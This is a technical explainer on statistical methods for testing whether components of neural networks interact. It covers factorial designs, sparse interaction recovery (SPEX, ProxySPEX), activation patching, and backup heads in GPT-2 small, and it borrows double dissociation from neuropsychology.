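In a designed experiment, the researcher chooses in advance which components to change in each run, usually several together. A full factorial design uses every combination, so four components need 16 runs. A fractional factorial design uses only a chosen subset of the combinations, so it cannot distinguish some effects from each other.

A tester can study heads A, B, C and D in eight runs by using every combination of A, B and C and setting D to their product. In the table below, +1 means the head is present and −1 means it is removed.

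| Run | A | B | C | D = ABC | A×C | B×D | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1.5 |

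To estimate an effect, the tester multiplies each margin by the matching column and averages the results. The A×C column gives 0.5, but the B×D column is identical, so the eight runs fit 2 + A + 0.5AC and 2 + A + 0.5BD equally well. Statisticians call such effects confounded, or aliases of each other. In this design, A×B is also an alias of C×D, and A×D is an alias of B×C. Each main effect is an alias of the three-way interaction between the other three heads.

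Cancellation is the more serious problem for a claim of independence. Suppose the claim is that A and B form one module and C and D another. If the A×C interaction were +0.5 and the B×D interaction −0.5, they would cancel in every run, and the data would look perfectly additive even though both interactions are between the modules. Another eight runs with D set to −ABC would separate the two interactions, but the experiment would then use all 16 runs of the full design.

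Random combinations can cause a milder version of the same problem when two columns happen to be nearly identical. Erramilli therefore recommends testing any fitted interaction on combinations that were not used in the fit and for which the rival explanations predict different results.

### Fitting an ANOVA table to a network

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) extends factorial analysis to trained networks with continuous inputs. It divides each input's range into a few bins, then fits the network's outputs with a constant, a table of main effects for each input and a table of interactions for each pair of inputs. It shifts the tables so that their rows and columns sum to zero, then measures the strength of each interaction by the root-mean-square of its table. With five two-level inputs, this is identical to a classical factorial analysis.

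In tests on small networks with five to eight inputs, ORACLE generally ranked the strongest pairs more accurately than methods based on Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs by averaging over combinations of them. On a data set about aerofoil noise, its ranking score (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.98 with five bins to 0.85 with nine, because many bins then held too little data. A simpler method that averaged the outputs for each pair separately scored 0.99 on that data set, compared with 0.91 for the full ORACLE fit.

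ORACLE suits problems with a few meaningful inputs. It omits interactions among three or more inputs, and Kim and colleagues found it less competitive on the internal representations of image and text models. It also would not save runs on GPT-2 small's heads. With each head either on or off, the fit has 10,441 coefficients, so it needs at least as many runs as testing every pair directly.

### SPEX and the assumption of sparsity

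A method that uses fewer runs than there are possible interactions has to assume something about those interactions, usually that only a few are large (sparsity). *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) applies this assumption to the Fourier expansion of a model's output as a function of which parts of the prompt are masked. It also assumes that the large coefficients mostly involve few inputs, typically fewer than five.

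SPEX uses confounding deliberately, in three steps:

1. It chooses masks that combine all 2ⁿ coefficients into 256 sums. If large coefficients are rare, many sums contain at most one. It does this with three different groupings, so that two coefficients confounded in one grouping will probably be separate in another.
2. It repeats the masks with chosen sets of inputs flipped between on and off. Each flip reverses the sign of a coefficient if the interaction includes an odd number of the flipped inputs. The pattern of signs therefore identifies the inputs involved. The flips follow an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy channels, so a few wrong signs do not spoil the answer.
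3. It accounts for each identified coefficient in the other sums that contain it, which can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum. The process repeats until the results stop changing.

SPEX takes roughly 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness with *R*², the share of the variance in the model's output that the recovered coefficients predict on new random masks. SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score inputs one at a time. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the interactions are not sparse.

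### ProxySPEX and its test on attention heads

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by adding a second assumption, hierarchy. This means that a large interaction usually comes with large effects for smaller sets of the same inputs. The method has four steps:

1. Mask random subsets of the inputs and record the model's output for each. In the main tests the number of masks ranged from 2*n* log₂ *n* to 8*n* log₂ *n*, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 inputs.
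2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. These are many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks.
4. Re-estimate the kept coefficients by regression if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

The fitted trees were about 15% to 25% more faithful than an additive model. To check for hierarchy, Butler and colleagues examined the largest coefficients that SPEX had found in 20 examples from each of two tasks. When they dropped one input from a large interaction, the remaining set also had one of the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time.

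The trees did worse on artificial functions made only of five-way interactions. A tree chooses its splits one input at a time, and in a pure five-way interaction no single split improves the prediction. Relying on hierarchy reduces the computation needed for the search, but ProxySPEX tends to miss interactions among inputs that have no visible effects individually or in smaller groups.

Butler and colleagues also applied the method to heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions on American history. They studied three groups of 96 heads, from layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. For each group they set 5,000 random subsets of heads to zero and measured accuracy on 120 of the questions, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining questions, the pruned networks were more accurate than those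 chosen by an additive model or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions accounted for more of the variance in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

The pruning result is good evidence that interactions between heads matter, because it held on questions not used in the fit. The figures for interactions within a layer are harder to interpret because, after removing heads, the researchers scaled up the remaining heads in that layer to compensate. Each head's contribution therefore depended on how many others in its layer remained, which builds some interaction into the experiment. The scaling rule was the same at every depth, so it does not by itself explain the increase in deeper layers. Accuracy on 120 questions is also a coarse measure, since one question changes it by 0.8 percentage points.

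Directly testing all 4,560 pairs among 96 heads would have taken 4,657 versions of the model, slightly fewer than the 5,000 subsets, so sampling did not save runs on pairs here. But the random subsets gave information about larger sets, and about how heads behave when around half of the others are missing.

A 2026 successor, ProxySHAP, also fits trees but calculates their interactions faster. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested it on 54 data sets and found lower errors than with ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. ProxySHAP can correct for the trees' mistakes by estimating the interactions in the part of the output they failed to predict. The variance of this correction can grow in proportion to *n*ᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs, where *n* is the total number of inputs and *k* is the number in an interaction.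 For 144 heads, *n*ᵏ⁻¹ is 144 for pairs and 20,736 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is much larger than *n*ᵏ⁻¹.

Without the correction, the trees give a score of exactly zero to any set of inputs that never appear together on a path through a tree. Those inputs may still interact, because the trees may have fit the sampled runs without using that combination.

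### Confirming an interaction and ruling one out

When a search reports an interaction, a tester can check it by removing the components separately and then together. This works whether the search used weights, derivatives or samples, and it doesn't rely on sparsity. For example, in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing eleven related heads together from GPT-2 small lowered the logit margin by 1.30, while their separate effects added up to 0.67. The check should use prompts that the search didn't use, because the largest of thousands of estimates is probably too large. It should also correct for the number of interactions tested.

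There is no equivalent check for an interaction that a search did not report. There is reasonably good evidence that interactions are sparse. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that the vast majority of interactions in language models were close to zero. But many small interactions can have a large combined effect. For example, a claim that two groups of 72 heads are independent covers 5,184 pairs with one head in each group. If each pair's interaction accounted for 0.001% of the output's variance, together they would account for about 5%. A surrogate that kept 200 coefficients could not represent most of them.

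A high faithfulness score does not rule out interactions either. Erramilli fitted an additive model to the effects of interventions on refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. It explained 98.3% of the variance on held-out interventions, and adding pairwise terms did not detectably improve it. That is a good reason to use the additive model for prediction. But if the claim being tested allows interactions to account for at most 1% of the variance, the unexplained 1.7% leaves room for interactions above that limit.

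A tester can check whether two groups of heads are independent by measuring the total interaction between them, without identifying the individual interactions. The swap test for two halves of a prompt also works here. The tester draws two random masks for each group, runs the model with each of the four combinations, and estimates the combined interaction variance from *D* as before. With 500 draws, this takes 2,000 masked versions of the model, however many pairs of heads there are, although the precision depends on how much *D*² varies between draws. The result applies only to the chosen rate of removing heads. If the total is too large, the tester can repeat the test on smaller groups to find where the interaction comes from.

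## Testing internal components by removing them together

Removing components one at a time cannot establish that they are independent, because it measures each one's effect only while all the others are working. Suppose components A and B can each do a job alone. The logit margin is 3 with both present, 3 with only one removed and 0 with both removed. Each single effect is zero, as it would be if the components did nothing. If the job instead needs both components, the margin is 0 whenever one or both are removed. Each single effect is then 3, but removing both also lowers the margin by only 3. The single effects therefore add up to less than the joint effect when components are redundant, and to more when they depend on each other.

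### A patch measures a pure effect plus an interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the result of activation patching usually includes an interaction as well as the component's own effect, even though patching changes only that component's output and leaves the rest of the run alone. Every component in a transformer has a bypass. For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream that passes around it plus the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Later layers respond nonlinearly to the sum of the head's output and the bypass, so the effect of changing one can depend on the other.

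Let *h* be the head's output on the normal prompt and *r* the bypass on the same prompt. On the altered prompt they are *h*′ and *r*′. Noising means copying a value from the altered prompt into the normal run, and denoising means the reverse. Together with the two unpatched runs, they make up a four-run test:

| Run | Bypass | Head | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | *r* | *h* | *Y*(*r*, *h*) |
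| Noising patch | *r* | *h*′ | *Y*(*r*, *h*′) |
| Denoising patch | *r*′ | *h* | *Y*(*r*′, *h*) |
| Altered prompt | *r*′ | *h*′ | *Y*(*r*′, *h*′) |

Denoising measures *Y*(*r*′, *h*) − *Y*(*r*′, *h*′). This is the pure effect, the change that travels only through the head while the bypass stays at its altered values. Noising measures *Y*(*r*, *h*) − *Y*(*r*, *h*′). Subtracting the pure effect from the noising effect leaves

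mediated interaction = *Y*(*r*, *h*) − *Y*(*r*, *h*′) − *Y*(*r*′, *h*) + *Y*(*r*′, *h*′).

A noising patch measures the pure effect plus the mediated interaction. A positive interaction means that the head matters more when the rest of the model is processing the normal prompt. The sign convention is reversed for joint removals, where a positive interaction means that each part matters more once the other is gone.

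### When the interaction is zero

Suppose the later layers squared the stream, and changing from the altered prompt to the normal one moved the head's output from 0 to 1 and the bypass from 0 to 2. The four margins, in the order of the table, would be 9, 4, 1 and 0, so the interaction would be 9 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 4. That equals the second derivative of the square (2) times the head's change (1) times the bypass's change (2).

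The general result has the same form. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so applying the fundamental theorem of calculus twice turns it into an average second derivative multiplied by the two changes. This gives the bound

|interaction| ≤ ‖*h* − *h*′‖ × ‖*r* − *r*′‖ × *C*

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. *C* is the largest curvature of the margin, as a function of the stream, anywhere in the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. The interaction is certain to be zero in two situations:

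- the head or the bypass has the same output on both prompts;
- the later layers respond additively to the two changes, as they do if they are linear in that region.

The available estimates of curvature are far too loose for a tester to use the bound to certify that an interaction is small. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derived a formula for the maximum curvature of one MLP layer. In five small transformers, the formula gave values 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature found by sampling. A similar formula for attention, which bounds how strongly a head responds to a change in its input, gave values that were too large by a median factor of about 170,000 when computed from the weights alone. Multiplying such factors across many layers would probably make the result meaningless, so the tester has to measure the interaction.

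The bound explains why the choice of altered prompt matters so much. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every head in GPT-2 small by noising effect and again by pure effect. When the altered prompt differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. On the John-and-Mary task, the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used entirely new names. With new names in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15.

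A tester can therefore make interactions almost disappear by choosing two nearly identical prompts, but this is poor evidence of independence. If the altered prompt only swaps the names, one name is still repeated, so the test misses the heads that detect repetition. One of these heads had the second-largest noising effect when the altered prompt had new names, but was not in the top 26 when the names were swapped.

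Some benchmarks have a similar weakness. Researchers often test their methods on transformers built by Tracr, a compiler that turns a hand-written program into weights, because they know in advance what each component does. Tracr stores each program variable in its own subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined, no mediated interaction exceeded 0.00001 for any component or pair of inputs. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on such programs and still fail on a trained language model.

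### The indirect-object task

The John-and-Mary task is called indirect object identification because the correct answer ("Mary") is the indirect object of the second sentence. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. Wang's team found this one partly by removing groups of heads together, which makes it unusually useful for studying interactions.

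The nine heads that detect the repeated "John" are two previous-token heads, three duplicate-token heads and four induction heads. The four that steer the model away from "John" are S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). Three name movers then copy "Mary" to the output, while two negative name movers push towards the wrong name. The remaining eight are backup name movers, although only four of them behave much like the name movers.

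Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The altered prompt in each pair had new names and no repetition. The table gives one head from each group, where L9H9 means layer 9, head 9.

| Group | Example | Pure effect | Mediated interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | L9H9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Backup name movers | L10H10 | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
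| Negative name movers | L10H7 | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |
| S-inhibition | L8H10 | 0.254 | 0.706 | 0.960 |
| Induction | L5H5 | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| Duplicate-token | L3H0 | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| Previous-token | L2H2 | −0.008 | 0.067 | 0.059 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads. Inserting its normal output into the altered run raises the margin by 2.575 logits, but corrupting it in the normal run lowers the margin by only 0.294. Another name mover, L9H6, ranks second by pure effect but 142nd by noising effect, at −0.473. A tester who used only noising would conclude that this head harms the task.

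Pure effects have the opposite problem. The induction head L5H5 has a noising effect of 1.082 but a pure effect of only 0.020, because its signal is of little use in a run where the heads that depend on it have no repeated name to process. The top 26 heads ranked by pure effect include only one of the nine early heads, while the top 26 ranked by noising effect include all nine. Neither effect measures what a head does independently of the others.

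These are also averages over prompts, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts was larger than the average effect.

### Removing a whole circuit

When a tester patches several heads at once, the joint effect is the sum of their individual noising effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more heads, as in the Möbius expansion. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets. To test only whether the circuit is independent of the other heads, a tester can run the four-run test with the circuit as one part and the other heads as the second.

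Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed heads by replacing their outputs with those from the altered prompt. Replacing the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 logits, and replacing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If the two effects were additive, replacing all 144 heads would lower the margin by 6.19. The measured drop was 3.68, which is smaller than the drop from replacing the circuit alone. The same comparison held on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The cross-interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, which comes to −2.52 with unrounded figures.

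The other heads' contribution changes sign when the circuit is replaced. They add 1.44 logits to the margin while the circuit is working, but afterwards they shift the margin towards the wrong name, so replacing them as well raises it by 1.08. Shi and colleagues, who developed hypothesis tests for circuits, reported a related result in 2024 after removing connections instead of heads.

The circuit is therefore not an additive module on this task. The usual check of a circuit replaces everything outside it and measures how much of the behaviour survives. That check produces only the 1.44 figure, so it would not have shown that the circuit is not additive.

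### Self-repair and backup heads

Removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small hardly affects its performance on the task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, setting these heads' outputs to zero reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, even though they had directly contributed 2.52. The contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. Heads outside the documented backup group therefore supplied about half of the compensation.

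A single score per head does not show which heads stand in for the name movers. For three of the four backups that resemble name movers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising each one had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Yet all four have negative mediated interactions, which might suggest that they do stand in. Among other backups, the effect of L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were not working, and L11H2 changed from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

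Conditional co-ablation searches for such heads systematically. The tester supplies a primary set, here the three name movers, and measures the effect of removing each other head twice, once with the primary set present and once without it:

score(*u*) = *E*(*z*_S − *z*_S+u) − *E*(*z*_0 − *z*_u)

Here *z*_0 is the intact model's list of logits, and the other subscripts show whether the primary set S, the candidate head *u*, or both have been removed. *E* measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability, averaged over prompts. A high score means that the head became more important when the primary set was removed.

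The second scan is necessary because a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component. Suppose the margin is *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and *b* is the backup's output, normally 1. When *q* is 1, the margin does not depend on *b*, so removing the backup has no effect and its gradient is zero. No score based on one component at a time in the intact model can therefore distinguish the backup from a component that does nothing. When *q* is 0, the margin equals *b*, and removing the backup reduces it from 1 to 0.

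The difference between the two effects also includes interactions of every order between the candidate and the primary set. Testing the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small this way requires 283 ablated versions of the model, compared with 567 for measuring only the pairwise interactions. However, the method measures only the combined effect of the interactions, so those of different orders can cancel.

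### How well conditional co-ablation works

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. The new score reached 0.941, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best standard method for estimating each head's contribution in the intact model, which uses gradients, reached 0.665. Each head's effect after the primary set was removed, without the subtraction, reached 0.758. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the first eight heads in the ranking, so the top of the ranking was less accurate than these figures suggest.

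As a control, the researchers tested whether removing any three heads of similar importance would expose the backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, in how much removing them reduced the margin, and in how much it changed the output overall. When each of these sets served as the primary set, recovery averaged about 0.40, which is below chance, so the score depends on which heads are removed as well as on how much the model is disrupted.

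The comparison with the intact model was not entirely fair, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. The researchers therefore built a second reference set of five dormant heads using only the intact model, and the score reached 0.983. A much simpler measure, which requires no removals, also did well. It ranks heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers, and it scored 0.93 on the documented backups and 0.955 on the second set. This result is consistent with the argument about dormant backups, because the measure compares pairs of heads.

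Freezing the selected heads gave better evidence that they perform the repair. After removing the name movers, the researchers fixed the eight top-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the documented backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

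The method did less well elsewhere. Its scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, removing the selected heads along with the primary set always did more damage than removing random heads with it, but a gradient-based method did about as well on average.

Researchers can test a proposed module by removing it and repeating the search for components that matter to the behaviour. If other components become more important for the same behaviour, the module is incomplete or has backups, and deleting it may not remove the behaviour.

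### Comparing additive and pairwise models

The backups are an example from one small language model. A tester can measure how much interactions matter in any group of components by fitting an additive model and a pairwise model to the same ablations, then comparing how well they predict the effects of new combinations. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) did this in *Structure is not mechanism* for DNABERT-2, a model trained to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences. Their components were ten rows of MLP weights with unusually large outputs. Each row computes one number that the layer adds to the stream.

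They fitted the models to 78 combinations of suppressed rows, tuned them on 20 more and tested them on another 20. The table gives *R*² on the test combinations. A negative *R*² means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

| Prediction | Rows at half strength | Rows fully removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted additive model | 0.517 | 0.581 |
| Additive model plus 45 pairwise terms | 0.888 | 0.790 |

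Adding the measured single effects was even less accurate, with an *R*² of −0.023 at half strength. The test set had only 20 combinations, but the pairwise model also had smaller errors all 100 times the data were randomly re-divided, at both strengths.

Removing one row in layer 9 raised the model's loss by 0.022, and removing another raised it by 0.006, but removing both raised it by 2.04. This pair also had the largest interaction in the fitted model, although the data used for fitting did not include the run that removed only these two rows.

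The opposite pattern occurred in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. Removing one row raised the loss by 287% and removing a second raised it by 2.2%, but removing both raised it by only 2.1%. Removing the first row therefore did no further harm once the second was gone. A failure to restore the weights properly could produce the same figures, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with independently written code and got identical results. They do not know what mechanism causes the pattern.

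These rows were candidates because they were extreme, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary components interact. They also contrast with Erramilli's refusal experiment, where adding pairwise terms did not detectably improve an additive model. Whether an additive model is good enough has to be tested for each behaviour and set of components.

### Components in different layers

Components can interact within a layer or across layers, since an early component can change the input of every later one. Khemais separated these two cases in the five small transformers, starting from a prediction that subtracts each removed component's own contribution and assumes that nothing else changes. The error of this prediction splits exactly into the errors from editing each layer on its own and a remainder that appears only when several layers are edited together.

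Over 1,440 measurements, the separate layers' errors had a median size of 0.31 logits. The cross-layer remainder, which measuring each layer separately would have missed, had a median size of 0.59. The two parts often partly cancelled, so the median total was only 0.30.

Khemais then looked for the indirect-object mechanism in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using five pairs of names. For each pair, a search over 336 heads and 28 MLP layers produced a circuit of six components. One head appeared in all five circuits. Three circuits contained both a head and an MLP layer, which allowed a four-run test across layers:

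| Names | Size of interaction relative to the two single effects |
|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.327 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.066 |

The other two circuits had no MLP layer to test. Khemais describes the overall result as mixed. Three measurements, each on the first head and MLP layer that the search found, show that cross-layer interactions occur in a model of this size but don't reliably show how large they usually are. The sign of the interaction did not follow any simple rule based on the effects of removing each component alone.

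### Does ablation put the network in an unnatural state?

Ablation may put a network in a state it never reaches on ordinary text, so an interaction between components could reflect how the network breaks instead of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared activations before and after three common kinds of intervention, including patching along a single average direction. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other, even when the model's answers were still highly accurate.

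Replacing a component's output with an average or with its output on another prompt, instead of with zero, does not avoid this problem. The average may not match the component's output on any actual prompt, and an output from another prompt may never occur alongside the other values in the current run. Removing several components together makes the problem worse because it replaces more of the network at once.

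The choice of replacement also changes what the experiment measures. If a component outputs 5 on both the normal and the altered prompt, patching it has no effect, while setting it to zero (zero ablation) removes the whole 5. In the five Qwen circuits, Khemais found that the effects of patching and zero ablation differed by 0.22 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 means patching fully restored the behaviour.

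Some findings still hold when the replacement values change. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the score for recovering the backup heads was 0.941 with zeros, 0.961 with values drawn at random from other prompts, and 0.974 with averages. Removing heads one at a time was less accurate and more sensitive to the choice of replacement, with scores from 0.603 to 0.753.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues made a similar comparison on a task where GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year. They measured the interactions between six pairs of early MLP layers, replacing the layers' outputs first with averages and then with values from an altered prompt. Every interaction kept its sign, but one fell by about a third, from 0.134 to 0.087. A claim about an interaction's sign is therefore safer than a claim that its size is below a strict limit.

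Another check is to vary the strength of an ablation. As the name movers in GPT-2 small were scaled down in steps, the backups' effect on the margin grew steadily from 0.047 to 0.104, so this self-repair also occurs under partial removal. The large interaction in DNABERT-2, by contrast, was 2.01 with both rows fully removed but only 0.05 with both at half strength. An interaction proportional to the product of the two reductions would have been a quarter as large at half strength, or about 0.50. Most of the interaction therefore appears only near complete removal, and Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that full ablation can push a model into a nonlinear failure.

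Another artefact comes from layer normalisation, a step that rescales the stream before each layer uses it. Removing a head changes the scale, which alters the influence of every remaining component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this by holding the scale at its original value. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, and recovery rose to 0.983, so rescaling was not the source of the signal.

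Severe damage can also resemble the loss of a specific function. In GENERator, a model that writes DNA sequences, Tzanakakis and colleagues found that removing one row of weights reduced the share of the letters G and C in the output from 42% to 31%. The share fell in the same way when they replaced the row with random weights, scaled to cause the same overall damage, so the drop alone doesn't show that the row controls the composition of the DNA. When an ablation impairs one particular behaviour, testers need a control like this, in which a different change does equal damage.

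## Testing whether damage to one function spares another

Testing a claim of selectivity requires measuring two behaviours after each removal. Neuropsychologists do the same with patients who have brain injuries. They look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares B, while damage to another part impairs B and spares A.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives an example from two patients with reading problems.

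| Patient | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PW | 13% | 67% |
| CAV | 55% | 36% |

Patient PW's results alone are a single dissociation. The damage may have hit a part that handles abstract words, but abstract words may simply be harder, in which case almost any damage would affect them first. Another patient, CAV, found abstract words easier than concrete ones, so difficulty alone cannot explain both patients' results.

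### Difficulty and shared resources

Bullinaria showed how difficulty produces a single dissociation in a network with 100 hidden units. He trained the network on regular items, which followed a consistent rule, and irregular items, which did not. Training pushed the regular items further past the threshold for a correct answer, so when he removed connections at random, the irregular items dropped below it first. Because the damage was spread over the whole network, the result did not depend on a module for irregular items.

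Two opposite dissociations can also have a single cause if they come from different amounts of damage. Suppose two tasks rely on the same resource in different ways:

| Share of the resource lost | Task 1 accuracy | Task 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 70% | 95% |
| 40% | 55% | 70% |
| 60% | 45% | 25% |

Destroying 60% of the resource harms both tasks more than destroying 20% does, even though the smaller lesion seems to impair task 1 selectively and the larger one impairs task 2 more than task 1. If both tasks always get worse as the resource shrinks, one lesion cannot harm task 1 more than the other does and task 2 less. A tester should therefore compare the two lesions on each task, as well as the two tasks under each lesion. The reading patients pass this check, because PW did worse than CAV on abstract words and better on concrete ones.

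Very small networks can pass the double dissociation test by accident. In networks with 30 hidden units, Bullinaria found that a single unit's contribution was often much larger than the total input to an output, so removing one unit could change the answer in either direction. As he made the networks larger, the apparent double dissociations became single dissociations.

### Separate modifiability

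Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, defines two parts of a process as modules if and only if each can change without the other changing. To apply this, a tester needs two manipulations, F and G, and two measures, M_A and M_B. In a language model, F and G could be ablations of two sets of heads, and the measures could be the logit margins for refusal and for arithmetic. The tester then has to establish four things:

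1. F changes M_A.
2. F does not change M_B.
3. G changes M_B.
4. G does not change M_A.

With only the first two findings, M_B might be a measure that nothing can change, such as accuracy on very easy sums. The third finding rules this out, but A might still change whenever B does, so the fourth is also necessary. The fourth is weak evidence without the third, because G might be too weak to change anything.

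The argument also assumes that each measure is pure, meaning it reflects only one of the parts. If the four findings do not all hold, either the parts are not separate or the measures are not pure, and you cannot tell which from the experiment. Two of the findings are that an effect is absent. Sternberg warns against accepting these by default when the data are imprecise, and recommends reporting how large an effect would have to be for the experiment to detect it. Ideally, F should leave M_B unchanged at every level of G. Checking this requires the four-run test with both behaviours measured in each run.

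Sternberg distinguishes his method, which divides the process behind one task into parts, from comparisons between tasks. Refusal and arithmetic are different tasks, so a double dissociation between them shows that damage can be selective, but not what parts either task consists of.

### Additive factors

Sometimes there is only one measure, to which both parts contribute. Sternberg's additive-factor method uses reaction time and rests on two premises:

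- the process has two parts, and F influences only the first while G influences only the second;
- the reaction time is the sum of the times that the two parts take.

The effect of changing F and G together is therefore the sum of the effects of changing each alone. If blurring a picture adds 40 milliseconds to a response and offering more answers adds 70, doing both should add 110. This is the same prediction as a zero interaction in the four-run test.

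Additive effects do not prove that there are separate modules. Henson (2011) points out in *How to discover modules in mind and brain* that a single module could add both influences and produce the same 110 milliseconds. An interaction does not reveal the number of modules either, because a single nonlinear module can produce one, even if the interaction reverses the direction of an effect.

Henson considers two measures much more informative than one, provided that each always rises or always falls as a module's output rises. Given that assumption, no single module can produce a reversed association, in which both measures move in the same direction between two conditions but in opposite directions between one of these and a third. The reading patients are an example if healthy readers serve as the third condition. Both scores fall from healthy readers to PW, but from PW to CAV one score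 rises and the other falls.

### Neurons, rotations and general linear maps

A tester who wants to damage two functions separately has to find something to damage. Saha and colleagues search for it at three levels. They multiply the list of neuron activations, *h*, by a matrix *Q*, and divide the result into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. The levels differ in which matrices they allow:

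- Neurons: *Q* can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- Rotations: *Q* can turn the activation space but not stretch it, so the blocks are perpendicular subspaces.
- General linear maps: *Q* can be any invertible matrix within a limit on its condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest. The subspaces need not be perpendicular.

Each level includes the one before. The last level is needed when, for example, one neuron holds *a* + *b*, another holds *b*, and later layers recover *a* by subtraction. Setting the first neuron to zero destroys *a* and spares *b*. Setting the second to zero destroys *b* but also changes the recovered value of *a* to *a* + *b*. No rotation makes it possible both to remove *a* without changing *b* and to remove *b* without changing *a*. A general map can convert the two neurons' values into *a* and *b*, so that either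 can be set to zero before converting back.

In the recurrent networks, the researchers trained *Q* together with two linear readouts, one to answer task A using only the first block and one to answer task B using only the second. The training therefore rewarded blocks that contained enough information for their task. To test the blocks, the researchers ran the network on 500 new trials per task and set one block to zero at every time step.

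Their double dissociation index is

DDI = max(0, min(*s*_A, *s*_B) − max(*c*_A, *c*_B))

where *s*_A and *s*_B are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is missing, and *c*_A and *c*_B are the drops when the other task's block is missing. The index is positive only if the smaller intended drop exceeds the larger side effect.

One experiment used ten tanh networks that saw moving coloured stimuli and had to report either the direction of motion or the colour, depending on a signal. These are the average accuracies with a general linear map:

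| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Remainder | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This is well below the scale's maximum of 1, partly because each question had two possible answers, so guessing scores 0.5 and a complete loss lowers accuracy by only 0.372. Indices from tasks with different chance levels are not directly comparable.

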